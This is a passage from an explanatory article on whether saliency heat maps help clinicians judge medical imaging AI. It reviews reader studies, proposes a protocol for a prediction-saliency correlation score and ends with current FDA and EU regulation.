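Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image, may be a harder case. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies three tests to heat maps from medical models of this kind. The first checks whether each map overlaps the marked finding more than it overlaps boxes placed elsewhere. The second compares the maps with radiologists' outlines, and the third covers 256 patches of the image in turn to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest radiographs passed all three.

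The classifiers' success is consistent with their low PSC values. The highlighted patches can affect the output on each original radiograph even if a small alteration can reverse the prediction without moving the highlight.

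## How should the score be used when a clinical model is being checked?

Hospitals show doctors saliency maps in the hope of helping them accept the software's correct findings and reject its wrong ones. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 radiographs. The software suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The participant then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation generated by the model, and 20 with both a map and text. Participants believed they were using four different programs, but the same classifier made every suggestion.

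Across all cases, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. But when the software was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less than those who saw both. Text seems to have made people more inclined to agree with the software, which helped when the advice was correct but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a map.

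Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Explanations helped most when correct advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In those cases, a map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over a map alone, so the map alone added only about 1.8 points. When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, so showing a good-looking map beside a wrong finding can be worse than showing no map.

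### Other evidence from readers

Most other studies also show little benefit from saliency maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

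Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. They left it out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. Only six of the 51 reviewed studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong advice, and two found that they did. Those two used similar cases, or arguments for and against a diagnosis, instead of heat maps alone.

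The gain was also tiny in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023). Radiologists detected 64% of cases with the prediction alone and 65% after also seeing a map, while their specificity stayed at 84%.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger gain. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM maps. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan a second time.

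In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students. On a five-point scale for understandability, participants rated heat maps 2.73, below the 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation. Heat maps also led to the most false diagnoses of any method. But each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so one hard case could account for that result.

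None of these studies shows whether maps with a higher PSC help readers more. The score can still be useful before a reader study, as an easy way to find maps that do not change with the model's output.

### A proposed protocol

There appears to be no established procedure for using PSC on a clinical model, so the steps below are a proposal. They address the weaknesses described earlier.

1. Fix the model version, the saliency method and the details of the calculation before looking at any results. Record how the calculation handles negative saliency values and how it turns a map into a distribution.
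2. Collect images from the hospital that will use the model, ideally from at least 200 patients for each finding. With 200 independent pairs, a PSC of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.60. With 50 pairs, the interval is about 0.26 to 0.68.
3. Make ordinary alterations at several strengths, including noise, changes in contrast, and small shifts and rotations. Extra noise can roughly imitate a lower radiation dose.
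4. Add optimised alterations like those in the original study, and score them separately as a test of deliberate tampering.
5. Undo any shift, rotation or flip on the new map before comparing it with the original. Leave out any edges that appear in only one of the two images.
6. Cover a wide range of prediction changes. For example, collect pairs with changes below 0.05 bits, between 0.05 and 0.3 bits, and above 0.3 bits. Choose pairs by their prediction change and never by their map change.
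7. Plot the pairs. Report the PSC with its confidence interval, Spearman's rank correlation, and the typical size of the map change, both when the prediction holds steady and when it reverses.
8. Score two controls on the same pairs: a new random map for every image, and one map that never changes.
9. Repeat the analysis for each finding and each kind of alteration.

Editing pixels cannot imitate every difference between images. For example, a patient's heart and lungs look different when the patient lies down, and testing that change requires two real radiographs of the same person. A radiologist should check that the disease did not change between them. For CT, Zhang and colleagues point out that the thickness of the reconstructed sections can strongly affect a model's estimates of a nodule's size and growth. A CT test should therefore include reconstructions of the same scan at different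 thicknesses.

Ordinary alterations may reverse too few predictions to fill the highest band in step 6. An evaluator with access to the model could then search for alterations that change the prediction, without constraining the saliency map. Filling the bands evenly can make the correlation higher than it would be in routine use, so the evaluator should also report the PSC for the ordinary alterations before any selection.

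Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) provide precedents for several of these steps in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a study of 25,554 chest radiographs from one site in Vietnam and two in the United States. They flipped the map for each mirror image back before combining it with the map for the original radiograph. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling patients instead of individual decisions wherever they could identify the patients. A PSC test that uses several altered copies of each radiograph needs the same precaution, because those copies are not independent.

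Their results also show why each finding needs its own analysis. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct findings from false alarms. For DenseNet-121 on the Vietnamese images, the AUC was 0.618 with all findings pooled, but the median within single findings was only 0.53, close to chance. Much of the pooled result came from differences between findings.

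Pooling findings could inflate PSC in the same way. If an alteration changes both predictions and maps more for edema than for cardiomegaly, the pooled correlation would be positive even if the two changes were unrelated within each finding.

The random control should have a PSC near zero. The software should report the unchanging control's PSC as undefined, not as zero. An edge detector is a useful third control because a saliency method that follows the model should score higher than the edge detector.

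The controls also show that no fixed number of bits counts as a large map change. Two maps of independent random values between 0 and 1 differ by only about 0.15 bits, because both spread their saliency over the whole image, while moving a single bright spot changes a map by 1 bit. A more practical comparison is how much the method's maps differ between two unrelated patients.

### Reading the results

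Suppose a developer tests four saliency methods for pleural effusion, each on 200 pairs of radiographs. The prediction stays almost the same in half the pairs and reverses in the other half. The table gives invented results, with map changes measured in bits.

| Result | Average map change, prediction steady | Average map change, prediction reversed | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High correlation, large changes | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
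| High correlation, small changes | 0.00005 | 0.00040 | 0.97 |
| Low correlation, large changes | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Low correlation, small changes | 0.00038 | 0.00039 | 0.12 |

These PSC values hold if the map changes within each half have a standard deviation of 0.04 bits when the changes are large and 0.00004 bits when they are small.

High correlation with large changes is the most encouraging result, because the map stays fairly steady when the prediction does and changes clearly when the prediction reverses. The developer should still check that the average in the second column is low, since PSC alone does not guarantee this.

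If the correlation is high and the changes are small, a radiologist would almost certainly see no difference between the two maps, and so would not learn from them that the prediction had reversed.

A low correlation with large changes in the saliency map means that it changes about as much whether or not the prediction does. A doctor comparing a patient's radiographs from two consecutive days might then mistake a change in the map for a change in the disease.

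If the correlation is low and the saliency map changes little, the map may not depend on the model, or the model may rely on the same part of the image for both answers. Deletion and weight randomisation can help the developer tell which.

### What a good score would not justify

A high PSC would not justify using the map to locate a lesion, because a map can follow the output and still highlight the wrong place. Testing whether it highlights the right place requires outlines drawn by experts. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 outlined findings on radiographs from Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who independently marked the same findings achieved 88.8%.

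A high prediction-saliency correlation would not make the prediction more likely to be right, since a map that follows the output will also follow its mistakes. In DenseNet-121, the raw Grad-CAM map adds up to the network's output score, apart from a constant, so Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a rearrangement of evidence already in that score, not an independent check on it.

In a test on 303,768 decisions from each network, adding the map's concentration on the chest to a measure of the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For DenseNet-121 on the Vietnamese images, 56.6% of the reported findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. On test images from the hospital that supplied the training data, selecting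 findings by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

The researchers measured only one property of the maps and did not test whether the maps followed changes in the output. But doctors in the study by Kayser and colleagues benefited when an explanation's quality matched the correctness of the advice, and PSC does not measure that match either.

A score applies only to the model and kind of images that produced it, so a software update or a new scanner requires a new test.

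### Guidance and regulation

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, published in August 2026, Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to confirm a finding independently even when the heat map is in the right place. If two explanation methods disagree strongly, they advise radiologists to consult validation data, raise the problem with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and make their own judgement rather than choose the method that fits their intuition. The reviewers recommend uncertainty estimates instead of saliency maps for judging how reliable a prediction is.

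They also note that the field has no generally accepted measure of explanation quality. When two vendors both advertise explainable products, a hospital has no meaningful way to compare them. In the radiological society's catalogue, Zhang and colleagues classify PSC as a research method to which regulatory authorisation does not apply.

No regulator appears to require PSC or a similar test. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device, whether or not it offers explanations. According to Durak and colleagues, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on transparency in June 2024. These encourage developers to describe a product's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, how the algorithm works.

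The European Union's AI Act classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover human oversight and the system's limitations. The Act's right to an explanation of a decision does not cover medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028.

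Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators against assuming that any explanation makes a product safer, because the evidence does not support that assumption. Until a rule or standard exists, a hospital can ask for PSC results when it buys software. It can also run its own tests with ordinary image alterations, without access to the model's internals, if the vendor supplies the numerical saliency values and not just a coloured overlay.
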